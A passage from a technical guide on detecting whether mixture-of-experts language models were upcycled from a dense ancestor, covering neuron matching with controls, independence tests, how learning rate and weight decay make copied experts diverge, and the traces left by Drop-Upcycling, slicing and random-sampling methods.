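Comparing neurons at the same position gives an average cosine of −0.06 for expert A and −0.17 for expert B, so neither looks related to the ancestor. The best pairings, in bold, raise the averages to 0.89 and 0.83. No pairing could give a higher average, because each bold entry is the largest in its row.

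Neuron B4 has drifted furthest and is equally similar to the ancestor's first and third neurons, so its similarities alone don't determine its match. The assignment pairs B4 with the third neuron because B3 fits the first much better than the third.

Matching the experts directly to each other is harder. The correct pairing gives them a similarity of 0.64, but A3 has a cosine of 6/9 with both B1 and B2, so its match again depends on how the other neurons are paired. Against the ancestor, A3's best cosine was 8/9 and its second best was only 4/9.

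### Controls need the same search

Expert A can also be compared with an unrelated layer whose four neurons are (3, 0, 0, 0), (0, 3, 0, 0), (0, 0, 3, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 3). Comparing neurons in the same positions gives an average cosine of exactly 0. The best pairing matches A's neurons, in order, with the unrelated layer's second, first, fourth and third neurons, which raises the average to 0.50.

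The search raises the score for two unrelated layers from 0 to 0.50 without changing either layer. Their cosines are positive or negative by chance and roughly cancel in any pairing chosen in advance, but the search tries all 24 pairings and keeps one in which positive cosines outweigh negative ones. The fair comparison is therefore between expert A's optimized 0.89 and the unrelated layer's optimized 0.50. Comparing 0.89 with the unoptimized 0 would exaggerate the evidence, and comparing an unrelated expert's optimized score with 0 would lead an examiner to infer an ancestor that doesn't exist.

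Reordering increases similarity less as vectors get longer, and random matrices of Mixtral's size reach a similarity of only about 0.06. Lo and colleagues found that reordering greatly increased the similarities between experts in DeepSeekMoE and Grok-1, but only to around 0.01.

When the comparison searches for the best pairing of neurons, the controls have to contain different neurons, as the wrong layers and unrelated models in step 6 do. Shuffling the ancestor's own neurons works as a control for a comparison by position, but a search undoes the shuffle and returns the same score.

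The examiner also has to test as many unrelated models as candidate ancestors. Someone who compares an expert with ten dense models and reports the best score should compare that score with the best from ten unrelated models. For single neurons, the threshold can be the score that only 1% of matched pairs exceed in the controls. If 71% of pairs exceed it in the real comparison, about 70% of the neurons have a match that chance does not explain.

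### What neuron order proves

Suppose nobody has shuffled the neurons. Then the order that the search recovers is evidence in itself, and it needs no controls. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, built a test on this idea. They match the rows of two models' up matrices by cosine and then ask whether neuron 1 tends to match neuron 1, neuron 2 to match neuron 2, and so on. Their measure is the Spearman rank correlation,

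r = 1 − 6 Σ (π(i) − i)² / (n(n² − 1))

where π(i) is the position of neuron i's partner and n is the number of neurons. It equals 1 if every neuron matches its own position. Ordinary training treats all positions in a feed-forward layer alike, so for two models with independent starting weights every pairing is equally likely, and r is close to 0. With 14,336 neurons its standard deviation would be about 0.008. The argument holds whatever data the models saw, and it gives an exact probability of a chance result for each layer. Zhu and colleagues then combine the layers.

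The test was run on all 210 pairs of 21 models that share Llama 2 7B's architecture. It identified all 69 related pairs, with p-values too small for the computer to represent (below about 10 to the power −308). One of the models, Llemma, was derived from Llama 2 through further training on 750 billion tokens, more than a third of the number used to train Llama 2 itself.

For heavily trained experts, counting the neurons that match their own position should be more sensitive than r. If the search correctly matches only 0.1% of 14,336 neurons and scatters the rest at random, r is about 0.001, which is indistinguishable from zero. But those correct matches put about 14 neurons at their own position, while chance would produce one on average. The probability of 14 or more by chance is roughly one in 200 billion.

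Both measures fail after a single shuffle. For that case, Zhu and colleagues run text through both models, match neurons whose gate outputs rise and fall together, do the same for the up outputs, and check whether the two matchings agree. Unlike matching by weights, matching by activations needs data (*Model Merging*, 2026), but it works even when the two models' hidden sizes differ. In 141 pairs of independent models, the test's p-values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values should be, although Zhu and colleagues have no proof that this always holds. For every related pair, the p-value was again too small to represent.

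They also trained two OLMo models with 7 billion weights on the same data from different random starting weights. At four checkpoints between 100 million and 18 billion tokens, the output ranged from 0.027 to 0.81, so shared data alone did not make the models look related. Such pairs are also good controls for the similarity measures.

In another experiment, they replaced single feed-forward layers of Vicuna, a model fine-tuned from Llama 2, with layers twice as wide, trained from random weights to imitate the outputs of the old ones. The test still connected all 32 new layers to Llama 2, with values from about 10⁻²⁶ down to 10⁻⁶¹⁴. Imitation had evidently recreated many of the original neurons, so an expert whose neurons match a dense layer could be either a shuffled copy or a close imitation. But nothing in training from random weights favors the original neuron order, so an expert that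 also keeps that order is almost certainly a copy.

None of these tests shows the direction of descent. Zhu and colleagues point out that theirs can't distinguish a model's parent from another model with the same parent. If the examiner has both the true ancestor and a fine-tuned version of it, the ancestor should be more similar to the experts in most layers, and by a similar factor. The dense model could also be the descendant, if someone made it by extracting one expert from a mixture. It would then be far more similar to its source expert than to the others, whereas an upcycled model's ancestor is usually about equally similar to all its experts.

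### Layers that no longer line up

Zhu and colleagues also matched layers between models of different depths, Llama 3.1 8B with 32 blocks and Llama 3.2 3B with 28, which Meta made by pruning the 8B model. They tested all 896 pairs of feed-forward layers and accepted those with a p-value below 0.0001. At that threshold, chance should produce about 0.09 false matches across all the pairs.

Every block of the smaller model matched exactly one block of the larger, in the same order, and blocks 11, 17, 23 and 29 of the larger model had no match. The neuron pairing in the first block showed that the smaller model's 8,192 neurons were spread across all 14,336 positions of the original layer, rather than being the first 8,192.

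An examiner can use the same method on an upcycled model whose developer removed, added or moved blocks. The pattern across the whole table is stronger evidence than any one entry. Accidental matches would not fall in sequence, and with a real ancestor, all eight experts in a layer should match the same dense block.

### Pairing experts between two mixture-of-experts models

The assignment step can also match whole experts instead of neurons. For a pair of Mixtral-sized layers, the table is eight by eight, and solving it takes almost no time. Filling it in is harder if the neurons might be shuffled, because each of the 64 possible pairs of experts needs a neuron matching before the two can be compared properly.

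Tran and colleagues avoid most of that work by pairing the experts first, then matching neurons only within the chosen pairs. One version pairs experts by router rows and the other by Gram matrices. They tested both versions on image models in which one layer had four experts, giving 24 possible orders. They ranked the orders by how much performance dropped when they blended two models' weights. On average, both versions chose an order between about the second and fifth best. The experts in these models had started from random weights, so there was no inherited pairing to recover, and the methods should do better where there is one.

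The choice between the two versions matters more for questions of ancestry. Router rows can show that one mixture-of-experts model descends from another, but not that different developers upcycled two models from the same dense model, because each developer would have created a new router.

The table of expert similarities can show whether a second model continued training from the first or the two were converted separately from one dense model. Suppose each model has eight experts, and every expert has a similarity of 0.6 to the dense ancestor and so about 0.36 to its siblings. If the second model continued from the first and each expert kept a similarity of 0.9 to its earlier self, the table has eight entries near 0.9, one in each row and column, and 56 near 0.32. If the models were converted separately, all 64 entries are near 0.36 and no expert has a true partner. The matching algorithm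 returns a pairing in either case, so the examiner has to check that the chosen entries are clearly higher than the rest.

### Rebuilding an unknown ancestor

If the dense ancestor is missing, the examiner can use the average of the experts in its place, but only after putting their neurons in matching order. To do this, the examiner picks one expert as a reference and matches the neurons of the others to it. In the four-neuron example, the average of the two aligned experts has a similarity of 0.95 to the ancestor, compared with 0.89 and 0.83 for the individual experts.

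The first alignment can be poor if the reference expert has drifted far, so it is worth matching each expert again, this time against the average of the others. If eight experts have a pairwise similarity of 0.36, each has a similarity of 0.54 to the average of the other seven. Neurons that were hard to match between two experts become easier to match, and the examiner can repeat the process until the pairings stop changing.

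Matching experts in a chain, with the second matched to the first, the third to the second and so on, is riskier because the errors add up. *C²M³* (2024) demonstrates this with Git Re-Basin, a common method for aligning networks. After a cycle of pairwise matchings back to the starting model, the neurons were not in their original order. The paper's alternative method aligns all the models jointly, which guarantees that the matchings agree.

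Ai, Wei and colleagues (2025) compute an average of this kind in *ResMoE* to compress models. They look for a common expert, and an ordering of each real expert's neurons, that together minimize the total squared difference. They prove that this is equivalent to finding a Wasserstein barycenter, a kind of average for sets of points with no fixed order. They store the common expert once, plus a reduced version of each expert's difference from it.

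Their results suggest that Mixtral's experts have a large common part. When they cut the expert weights to a quarter by deleting the smallest ones, accuracy on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, fell from 74.1% to 36.1%. When they subtracted the common expert first and cut only the differences, accuracy was 69.4%. Subtracting a plain average of the experts, without reordering, did almost as well, at 67.4%, as one would expect if the neurons were already in matching order.

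Git Re-Basin also returned the plain average for most of Mixtral's layers. Ai and colleagues take this as a sign that the method doesn't scale to such a large model. The plain average may instead be the right answer for those layers, because Lo and colleagues found that the neurons of Mixtral's experts had hardly changed order. However, the common expert from Git Re-Basin led to an accuracy of only 46.1%, so the method probably did harm in the layers it reordered.

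The average of a set of experts can resemble a dense ancestor even when there is none, because each expert is part of the average. Eight unrelated experts, for example, each have a cosine similarity of about 0.35 (1/√8) to their own average. The examiner should therefore leave each expert out of the average it is compared with, and should run the same procedure on a model known to have been trained from scratch.

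The method also fails when the experts have drifted too far apart for their neurons to be matched, unless the neurons are still in their original order. Chakrabarti and colleagues describe the 128 experts per layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B as nearly at right angles to each other. The average of 128 such experts has a similarity of 0.09 to each of them, and it can't be used to tell whether they ever had a common source.

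Some models have several ancestors. *Symphony-MoE* (Wang, Peng and Yu) builds the experts of one model from four fine-tuned dense models, which derive from Qwen2.5, its coding version and the older Qwen2. Averaging these experts together would produce a layer that none of the ancestors contained. An examiner should check the table of sibling similarities before averaging and, if the experts fall into groups, average each group separately.

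Shuffled neurons can also result from that method, without any intent to hide an expert's origin. Wang and colleagues choose one dense model as an anchor and reorder the neurons of the others to match its activations. Experts from the anchor should keep their ancestor's neuron order, while experts from the other models lose it.

### What the search costs

For one Mixtral expert and one dense layer, each of the three cosine tables has 14,336 rows and columns, or about 206 million entries. Each entry requires 4,096 multiplications and as many additions, so the three tables require about 5 trillion operations. A graphics processor that performs 100 trillion operations a second would need about 0.05 seconds for one expert and 13 seconds for all 256.

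The assignment takes up to about n³ steps, which is 2.9 trillion for 14,336 neurons. This is fewer than the multiplications require, but the steps are much harder to speed up. The entries of a cosine table don't depend on each other, so a processor can compute thousands at once. An assignment algorithm improves a partial pairing through changes that each depend on the earlier ones, and it has to read scattered entries from a 0.8-gigabyte table. At a billion steps a second, the worst case is 49 minutes for one expert and almost nine days for 256. Real copies usually take much less time because most neurons have an obvious partner, so the controls are likely to be the slowest part.

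The computation required has been a practical obstacle in published work. Lo and colleagues reordered neurons in only a few layers because of it. Ai and colleagues abandoned a comparison with an older alignment method, which matches one matrix at a time, after it had taken more than four days.

Small experts take far less computation to match, since the number of steps grows with the cube of the number of neurons. An expert with 1,408 neurons, as in DeepSeekMoE, needs at most 2.8 billion steps, or about three seconds.

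An examiner can often avoid the full search. Comparing neurons at the same position takes well under a second per expert, and if most of those cosines are far above the control level, the neurons are still in order and no search is needed. Otherwise, the examiner can match a random 1,000 of the expert's neurons against all 14,336 in the dense layer. This reduces the worst case from 49 minutes to about 14 seconds and still gives a good estimate of the share of neurons with a real partner. The controls then need samples of the same size, because when only 1,000 neurons are matched against 14,336, more of them can be paired with their best match, which slightly raises the scores that occur by chance.

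## Training runs that measure how fast experts diverge

An examiner can conclude little from a parent similarity of 0.6 without knowing roughly how quickly copied experts normally change. Several groups have measured this in controlled runs, where they made the copies themselves and knew how training continued. In some runs the experts hardly changed, and in others they lost more than a third of their similarity to the parent. Much of the difference comes from the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights.

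### Copied and random experts side by side

In *Skywork-MoE*, Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2024) compared copied experts with experts that started from random values. They trained a dense model with 0.3 billion weights on 300 billion tokens. They then built models with eight experts from the checkpoint at 100 billion tokens, the checkpoint at 300 billion, or random values, and trained each model on another 300 billion tokens. They recorded the average similarity between the experts throughout this second stage of training.

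Sibling similarity declined in every model with copied experts. In the model that started from random values, it stayed at zero throughout, even though the experts had trained inside one network, on one mixture of data, for as long as the copies had. High sibling similarity in a finished model is therefore hard to explain by shared training alone, although this evidence comes from a single small model.

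The experts diverged at different speeds in the copied models. In the model with the lowest learning rate, they stayed the most similar, and that model also performed worst. Wei and colleagues therefore recommend that developers monitor expert similarity. Developers who do so will adjust training until the experts separate, so better upcycled models may well show fainter traces of upcycling.

### Fine-tuning leaves the copies almost intact

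*DeRS* (Huang, Ye and colleagues, CVPR 2025) reports the smallest changes on record, in MoE-LLaVA-Phi, an image-and-text model built from the dense language model Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion weights. Every other block has four experts, and each token uses two. After fine-tuning on the roughly 665,000 examples in LLaVA-mix-665k, the experts had parent similarities of 0.9992 to 0.9994 in the first mixture-of-experts layer and 0.9997 to 0.9998 in the last.

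A cosine of 0.9992 corresponds to a change about 4% as long as the original weight vector, if the two are at right angles. In a related model, Huang and colleagues deleted 90% of the entries in each expert's difference from the ancestor with hardly any effect on performance.

The ancestor in this comparison was a dense Phi-2 model that the developers had fine-tuned on other image-and-text data before copying its layers. An examiner who had only Microsoft's public release of Phi-2 would be using an earlier checkpoint and would find somewhat lower parent similarities.

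The published table also allows a test of the product rule. Two experts with parent similarities of 0.9994 and 0.9992 should have a sibling similarity of 0.9986 if they drifted independently, but the measured value was 0.9991. Solving the exact equation for the residual similarity gives an average of about 0.36 over the six pairs in the first layer, though this estimate is rough because the published figures have only four decimals. The experts had evidently moved partly in the same direction, probably because copied experts begin as the same function, so similar tokens push corresponding neurons in similar directions.

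Shared drift of this size barely changes sibling similarity while parent similarity is near 1. At a parent similarity of 0.6, it would put sibling similarity at 0.59, well above the 0.2 to 0.4 of Mixtral's experts. If Mixtral was upcycled from a model close to Mistral 7B, the shared part of the drift must have faded as training continued.

### Equal tokens, different learning rates

The clearest evidence about learning rates comes from an NVIDIA study, *Upcycling Large Language Models into Mixture of Experts*. He, Khattar and colleagues (2024) started from Nemotron 2B, a dense model with 2 billion weights that had been trained on 1.1 trillion tokens. Its learning rate had risen to 0.0002 during that training and then fallen to 0.00002. They upcycled the model and continued training it for about 110 billion tokens under three schedules. One kept the rate at 0.00002. The other two raised it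 again, to 0.0001 or 0.0002, and then gradually lowered it to 0.00002.

At the constant low rate, the similarity between the upcycled model and its ancestor stayed close to 1. At the two higher rates, it fell to between 0.6 and 0.7. All three runs used the same number of tokens, so anyone using similarity alone to estimate when the copying happened would have thought the first run was far shorter than the others.

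The table compares these runs with the upcycled models of Wei and colleagues. The third column adds up the learning rates of all the steps in a run and divides the sum by that of the constant-rate run in the same study. (It assumes equal batch sizes within each study and ignores the short warm-up at the start.)

| Study | Learning rate | Relative sum of rates | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Constant at 0.00002 | 1 | Close to 1 with the ancestor |
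| He and colleagues | From 0.0001 down to 0.00002 | 3 | 0.6 to 0.7 with the ancestor |
| He and colleagues | From 0.0002 down to 0.00002 | 5.5 | 0.6 to 0.7 with the ancestor |
| Wei and colleagues | Constant at 0.0003 | 1 | Highest between siblings |
| Wei and colleagues | From 0.0012 down to 0.0003 | 2.5 | Lower between siblings |
| Wei and colleagues, earlier checkpoint | From 0.0018 down to 0.0003 | 3.5 | Lower between siblings |

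In both studies, the run with the smallest sum kept the most similarity. He et al. also found that the higher rates eventually gave the better model, although the constant rate was ahead at first. They suggest that a higher rate lets the model leave the solution where the dense model settled and find a better one.

Their similarity figure is a single average over all the model's layers. If it includes the attention layers, as their description suggests, the average similarity for the experts alone could be higher or lower.

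### Why learning rates add up

At each step, AdamW rescales the gradient so that its typical size hardly matters. Call the rescaled gradient u, the learning rate η and the weight decay λ. The algorithm then replaces the weights w with

(1 − ηλ) w − η u

The number of tokens affects this expression only through the number of steps, which also depends on the batch size (the number of tokens in each step). He and colleagues tried batches of 2, 4 and 32 million tokens. Training on 110 billion tokens takes about 55,000 steps with the smallest batch size and 3,400 with the largest, so at the same learning rate, the sum of rates would be 16 times as large with the smallest.

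If every step pointed the same way, the distance from the starting weights would grow in proportion to the sum of the rates, but real training changes direction. Suppose it keeps one direction until the rates have added up to some fixed amount, then turns at a right angle to all its earlier directions. Each stretch then adds the same amount to the squared distance, so the squared distance is proportional to the sum of the rates. For example, a hundred stretches of length 1 end at a distance of 10, not 100.

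Ritch found this relationship in Pythia-410M, a dense model whose developers published checkpoints from throughout its training. Ritch used the Spanner measure to calculate the squared distance between each checkpoint and the finished model. This squared distance was nearly linear in the sum of the learning rates over the remaining training steps (R² = 0.98).

Two short fine-tuning runs support the same conclusion. The distance was 0.0046 after 10 steps and 0.0176 after 100, an increase of 3.8 times. It would have grown 3.2 times if the squared distance increased at a constant rate, and 10 times if the movement were in a straight line.

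The Pythia result comes from one dense model with one schedule, in which more tokens always meant a larger sum, so it can't separate the effects of token count and the sum as cleanly as NVIDIA's runs do. Those runs also show that the sum alone doesn't determine how far the weights move. If the squared change were strictly proportional to the sum, a similarity of 0.7 at three times the sum would imply about 0.86 for the constant-rate run, but He and colleagues found a value close to 1. The dense model had already settled at a rate of 0.00002, and further steps at that rate may mostly have moved the weights back and forth. Raising the rate again appears to change the weights more than its contribution to the sum would predict.

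### What weight decay removes

At each step, the factor (1 − ηλ) in the update slightly shrinks the inherited part of the expert's weights. With a learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, both common values, the factor is 0.99997. The inherited part halves after ln 2 / 0.00003, or about 23,100, steps. This takes 92 billion tokens with batches of 4 million tokens, and 740 billion with batches of 32 million.

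The halving time again depends on the sum of the learning rates, which has to reach about 6.9 at this weight decay. A schedule that falls gradually from 0.0003 to 0.00003 has an average rate of 0.000165, so halving takes about 42,000 steps.

Cosine similarity falls only when new weights replace the old ones, not when the old ones merely shrink. In the simplest case, training keeps the expert's norm constant and the new weights are orthogonal to the ancestor. Parent similarity then equals the fraction of the ancestor that remains, which is 0.5 after 23,100 steps and 0.25 after 46,200.

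Under these assumptions, the neurons of two shuffled experts of Mixtral's size would become hard to match by their gate rows once each expert's similarity to the parent dropped below 0.26. At a constant learning rate of 0.0003, this would take about 45,000 steps, or roughly 180 billion tokens with batches of 4 million tokens. Matching an expert to the parent itself would remain possible until that similarity fell to 0.068, after about 90,000 steps, or roughly 360 billion tokens.

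Inherited weights can last much longer in real experts because gradients counteract the decay. When decay shrinks a weight that still improves predictions, the prediction error rises and the gradient pushes the weight back up until the two effects balance. A weight that no longer helps keeps shrinking, so the half-life of 23,100 steps applies only to inherited weights that the expert has stopped using.

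### Longer runs

Chu, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Mixture-of-Experts Specialization via Cluster-Aware Upcycling*, describe a case where renewal may have been strong. They took two versions of CLIP already trained on 4 billion image-text pairs, upcycled them with eight experts in every other block, and trained them on 1.3 billion more pairs. Experts that began as plain copies remained highly similar to each other, while those that began with different weights, each fitted to one cluster of the data, were less alike throughout.

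Going by the schedule that Chu and colleagues describe, the learning rate began near 0.0013 and fell to zero over about 40,000 steps for one model and 80,000 for the other. Summed over all steps, the rates come to about 25 and 50. A weight decay of 0.1 would then have shrunk inherited weights to 8% and 0.7% of their original size, respectively, unless gradients renewed them. Either the decay was much weaker than that, or gradients kept restoring a part that all the experts shared. An examiner would need the parent similarity as well as the sibling similarity to tell whether this shared part still came from the ancestor or was something the experts had since learned together.

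Dwivedi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Upcycling*, enlarged models that already had experts. In their main run, they took a model with 32 experts per layer, made more copies of the experts whose weights had the largest gradients, and trained the resulting 64-expert model for up to 380 billion more tokens. Their evidence about divergence is indirect because it comes from model quality. In tests with a model of about a billion weights, the enlarged model closed 35% of the quality gap between a 32-expert and a 64-expert model after 5,000 steps, 84% after 25,000 and 98% after 51,000.

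Dwivedi and colleagues attribute the improvement to the copies gradually specializing, which evidently takes tens of thousands of steps. The weights may not have moved far apart by then, since Huang and colleagues found experts that worked well even though their weights were almost identical to their ancestor's.

Duplication of this kind should also leave a different pattern from upcycling a dense model. If a developer copies each of 32 unrelated experts once, only 32 of the 2,016 possible pairs among the resulting 64 experts start out identical, whereas all 2,016 would if the experts came from one dense layer. As long as the similarities are above chance, an examiner can tell the two histories apart by counting how many other experts each expert resembles. When a developer copies some experts more often than others, the groups of copies differ in size, but most pairs are still unrelated.

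Long training can also move dense models far from where they started. Ritch compared nine dense models that had undergone continued pretraining, meaning further training on large amounts of text, with the models they started from. The median distance was 1.441 (95% confidence interval 1.140 to 1.559), compared with 0.141 between ordinary fine-tuned models and their bases and 1.568 between unrelated models. On this scale, continued pretraining had taken the typical model most of the way to looking unrelated to its base.

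However, the scale exaggerates the loss of similarity. Spanner summarizes each layer by multiplying weights in pairs, and the comparison between layers squares the result again. By this reference's estimate, the cosine of the distance falls roughly as the fourth power of the cosine between the weights. A distance of 1.441 has a cosine of 0.13, whose fourth root gives a cosine of about 0.60 between the weights. This is in line with the three Qwen2.5 specialists that Altaf examined, none of which had a weight similarity above 0.60 to its base.

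A pair of models in Ritch's data supports the estimate. The weights of Qwen3-1.7B differ from those of its base version by 9.4% of their length, so the fourth-power rule predicts a distance of 0.19. The measured distance was 0.287, but Ritch found that the embeddings accounted for 48% of its square. Without them, the distance is about 0.21.

### Where the trace lasts longest

Experts in the last mixture-of-experts layer seem to stay relatively similar to each other. In MoE-LLaVA-Phi, those experts had changed by 2.0% to 2.4% of their length, compared with 3.5% to 4% in the first such layer. Chu and colleagues found that sibling similarity in both the image and text encoders of CLIP fell with depth through most of the network, then rose in the final layer.

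The early layers are less consistent. Their experts stayed especially similar in the image part of CLIP, perhaps because all images share simple features such as edges. The text part varied less from layer to layer. An examiner who can match only a few layers should include the last one and some early ones, because a sample from the middle could miss the strongest evidence.

The trace probably lasts longer outside the experts. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) compares dense models trained from a common base on different subjects. The weights outside the feed-forward layers were more alike than those inside them, by 0.17 in one group of models and 0.08 in another, on a similarity measure called CKA that has a maximum of 1. Similar attention weights can help the examiner find an ancestor worth testing, but, as the first section explained, they can't prove that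 the experts are copies.

None of these measurements separates the gate, up and down matrices. The CLIP and MoE-LLaVA-Phi results give one figure for all of an expert's weights, and He et al. average over the whole model.

An expert's share of the tokens affects its drift less than one might expect. With 32 experts and two per token, each expert sees about a sixteenth of the batch. This makes its gradients noisier, but AdamW rescales them, so the steps don't shrink in proportion. Wei and colleagues tested whether a lower learning rate for the experts would compensate, cutting it to a quarter in one run. After they lowered all the rates to zero at the end of training, the cut made hardly any difference to the model's quality. Developers therefore have little reason to train the experts more slowly than the rest of the model.

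He and colleagues report that some experts receive no tokens when developers leave out the balancing term. The gradient of such a dead expert is zero, so only weight decay changes it, making it shorter without changing its direction. If it was dead from the start, its parent similarity would still be exactly 1 at the end of training, and its length would show how much decay had accumulated. An examiner should therefore look at the highest parent similarity in each layer as well as the average.

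### Whether training erases the trace completely

None of these studies describes copied experts that became as dissimilar as unrelated ones. The closest result is Ritch's comparison of two Pythia-410M runs that began from the same random weights. They were 0.38 apart after 512 steps and 1.55 apart at the end, close to the value for unrelated models. But random starting weights do nothing useful, so gradients don't act to preserve them, whereas a trained feed-forward layer has much more that is worth keeping.

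Ritch's measure would also miss a faint trace of shared ancestry. It always approaches its maximum after enough training, and the fourth-power rule means this happens early. A weight similarity of 0.2 would give a distance of about 1.569, which is indistinguishable from the 1.568 typical of unrelated models. Neuron matching would still work at that similarity for an expert of Mixtral's size, since it works down to 0.068. A distance near the maximum is therefore no evidence that the weights have lost all trace of their shared ancestry.

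The measured runs are also shorter than the longest training that upcycled language models receive. The similarity curves of Wei and colleagues end at 300 billion tokens, and those of He and colleagues end at about 110 billion. At 300 billion tokens, a model that Wei and colleagues trained from scratch had already overtaken all their upcycled models, but some developers train upcycled models for much longer. He and colleagues upcycled a model with 15 billion weights and trained it on a trillion tokens, and the Marco-MoE models were trained on about five trillion after conversion.

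## Upcycling methods that copy only part of the dense model

Experts that start as identical copies take many thousands of steps to specialize. Developers have tried to shorten that period by making the experts differ from the start. Some replace part of each copy with random values, some give each expert only a slice of the dense layer, and some build the experts from several models. Each method leaves a different trace than the standard recipe of Komatsuzaki and colleagues, which copies the whole layer into every expert, so a test designed for whole copies would miss some of these methods.

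Unless stated otherwise, the similarities below are predictions for the moment of conversion. If the experts drift independently during later training, that training multiplies parent similarity by *c*, the cosine similarity between inherited neurons and their originals, and sibling similarity by *c*².

### Replacing some neurons with random ones

Drop-Upcycling, a method from 2025, starts by making each expert a complete copy of the dense model's feed-forward layer. In each expert, the developer then randomly selects a fraction r of the neurons and replaces their gate rows, up rows and down columns with random values. Jiang and colleagues, who used the method for Marco-MoE, draw these values from a normal distribution with the mean and variance of the weights they replace, so the new neurons have about the same norm as the old ones.

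With r = 0.5, half of an expert's neurons still have a cosine of 1 with the ancestor's and the other half have a cosine near 0, so the parent similarity of the whole matrix is about 0.5. A given neuron remains unchanged in both of two experts with probability 0.5 × 0.5, so sibling similarity is about 0.25. For other values of r, parent similarity is about 1 − r and sibling similarity is about (1 − r)².

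Uniform drift can produce the same parent and sibling similarities as partial re-initialization. If training had moved every neuron until its cosine with the original was 0.5, parent similarity would be 0.5 and, by the product rule, sibling similarity would be 0.25. The examiner has to compare individual neurons to distinguish the two cases. After uniform drift, the neurons' cosines with the originals cluster around 0.5, while after partial re-initialization they form two groups, one near 1 and one near 0. The surviving neurons keep their positions, so the examiner doesn't need to search for matching neurons.

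Further training lowers the upper group's values and leaves the other group near 0. If the upper group ends at 0.6, the whole-matrix figure is 0.3, but there may be no individual neurons near 0.3, and the two groups are still easy to separate.

Ordinary training might also produce two groups, if some neurons hardly changed while others changed a lot. The examiner can check this by seeing which neurons are in the lower group. Drop-Upcycling chooses them separately for each expert, so with r = 0.5 about a quarter of all neurons should be in the lower group of both experts in any pair. If the same neurons are in the lower group in nearly every expert, uneven training is the likelier explanation.

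The survivors also make it easier to rebuild a missing ancestor. If a neuron survives in at least two experts, its copies match at the same position. With eight experts and r = 0.5, each neuron has a 247/256 chance of this, so the examiner could recover about 96% of the dense layer's neurons. Averaging the experts would instead mix survivors with random neurons, giving a similarity of only 0.85 to the ancestor.

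*SPRI* (Shan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that instead adds noise to randomly chosen entries of the copied matrices. This changes every neuron by about the same amount, as a small uniform drift would. Noise one tenth as large as the weights, added to half the entries, would leave cosines above 0.99.

It is unclear how much re-initialization helps. Jiang and colleagues argue that identical copies converge poorly over long training. He and colleagues re-initialized 50% of the expert weights in Nemotron 2B and saw no improvement. Chu and colleagues tested CLIP on the ImageNet image benchmark and measured accuracy of 57.1% with plain copies, 56.7% with r = 0.25, 56.0% with r = 0.5 and 55.7% with r = 0.75. Both sets of runs were much shorter than Marco-MoE's, so they don't rule out a benefit with longer training. Still, these results give developers a reason to choose a small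 r, which would leave more of the ancestor's weights in place.

### Cutting the layer into slices

Many recent models have dozens or hundreds of small experts in each layer. A whole dense layer doesn't fit into an expert with one eighth as many neurons, so He and colleagues cut the layer into slices of consecutive neurons and copied each slice several times. One of their main designs has eight slices with eight copies of each, which makes 64 experts, and each token uses eight of them.

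The dense layer's output is the sum of the outputs of all eight slices, so a new layer made of copied slices can reproduce it only if a token's eight experts include each slice exactly once. A router that chose eight of the 64 experts at random would do this about 0.4% of the time. He et al. found that the loss of such a model was very high and did not return to the dense model's level.

Their solution, virtual groups, starts the router with only eight different rows instead of 64. The first copy of every slice gets the first row, the second copy gets the second row, and so on. Experts with the same row get the same score, so the top eight always form one complete set of slices. He et al. also multiplied the expert weights by a constant, 4 for this design, to make up for the router's small weights. NVIDIA's Megatron Core library supports both steps, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts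 Models with Megatron Core*.

An expert made this way has a similarity of 1 to one slice of the ancestor and about 0 to the other seven. The expert and the whole dense matrix have different shapes, so the examiner can't compare them directly, but can compare the expert with each of the eight slices. The scaling constant doesn't affect these similarities, but neuron weight vectors about four times as long as the ancestor's would point to this particular method.

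Sibling similarity is 1 for copies of the same slice and about 0 otherwise. Each expert has seven identical siblings and 56 unrelated ones, so the average over all 2,016 pairs is 0.11. The table of pairs contains eight blocks of identical experts, but an examiner who looked only at the average might conclude that the experts were nearly unrelated.

Marco-MoE combines slicing with Drop-Upcycling. It starts from Qwen3-0.6B-Base, which has 3,072 neurons in each feed-forward layer. Jiang and colleagues cut each of these layers into eight slices of 384 neurons for the smaller model, which has 232 experts per layer, and into four slices of 768 for the larger, which has 256. They copied the slices to make the experts, then re-initialized part of each expert. If they copied every slice equally often, each layer has 29 experts from each slice in the smaller model and 64 in the larger.

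With r = 0.5, for example, two experts from the same slice would start with a similarity of 0.25. Only about 12% of the pairs in the smaller model and 25% in the larger come from the same slice, so the average sibling similarity would be 0.03 in the smaller model and 0.06 in the larger. This would be easy to miss in a plain average, even before further training.

Comparing experts with the ancestor works much better. Slicing keeps the neurons in order, so the examiner can compare an expert's gate matrix directly with each of the eight slices. In the smaller model, this matrix has 384 × 1,024 entries, or about 393,000. Unrelated matrices of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.0016, so a similarity of 0.02 to just one slice would stand out. Matching individual gate rows without using their order would be far less sensitive. Each row has only 1,024 entries and must be matched against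 3,072 candidates, so the matching fails for most neurons once their true cosine drops below about 0.125.

### Sampling neurons at random

ByteDance built its image and video model Mamoda2.5 from Wan2.2 5B, a dense model whose feed-forward layers have 14,336 neurons each. The new model has 128 experts per layer, each with 1,024 neurons. *Mamoda2.5* reports that the developers filled each expert by shuffling the dense layer's neurons with a different random seed and taking the first 1,024. These layers have no gate matrix, so a neuron consists of one up vector and one down vector.

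Every neuron in a new expert is an exact copy of one in the dense model, but the copies are in random order, so comparing neurons by position finds almost no matches. The expected number of the expert's 1,024 neurons that keep their dense-layer position is only about 0.07. The examiner has to search all 14,336 original neurons for each one's match. Right after conversion, that search would find all 1,024 matches.

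Sibling experts share far fewer neurons. Each expert includes a given neuron with a probability of 1,024/14,336, or 1 in 14, so two experts share about 1,024/14 = 73 neurons on average, with a standard deviation of 8. Those 73 are at different positions in the two experts, so a direct comparison again gives a similarity near 0. Even after perfect matching, the shared neurons contribute only 0.07 to the whole-matrix similarity. The other 951 neurons in each expert have no counterpart in the other, so they match only as well as chance allows.

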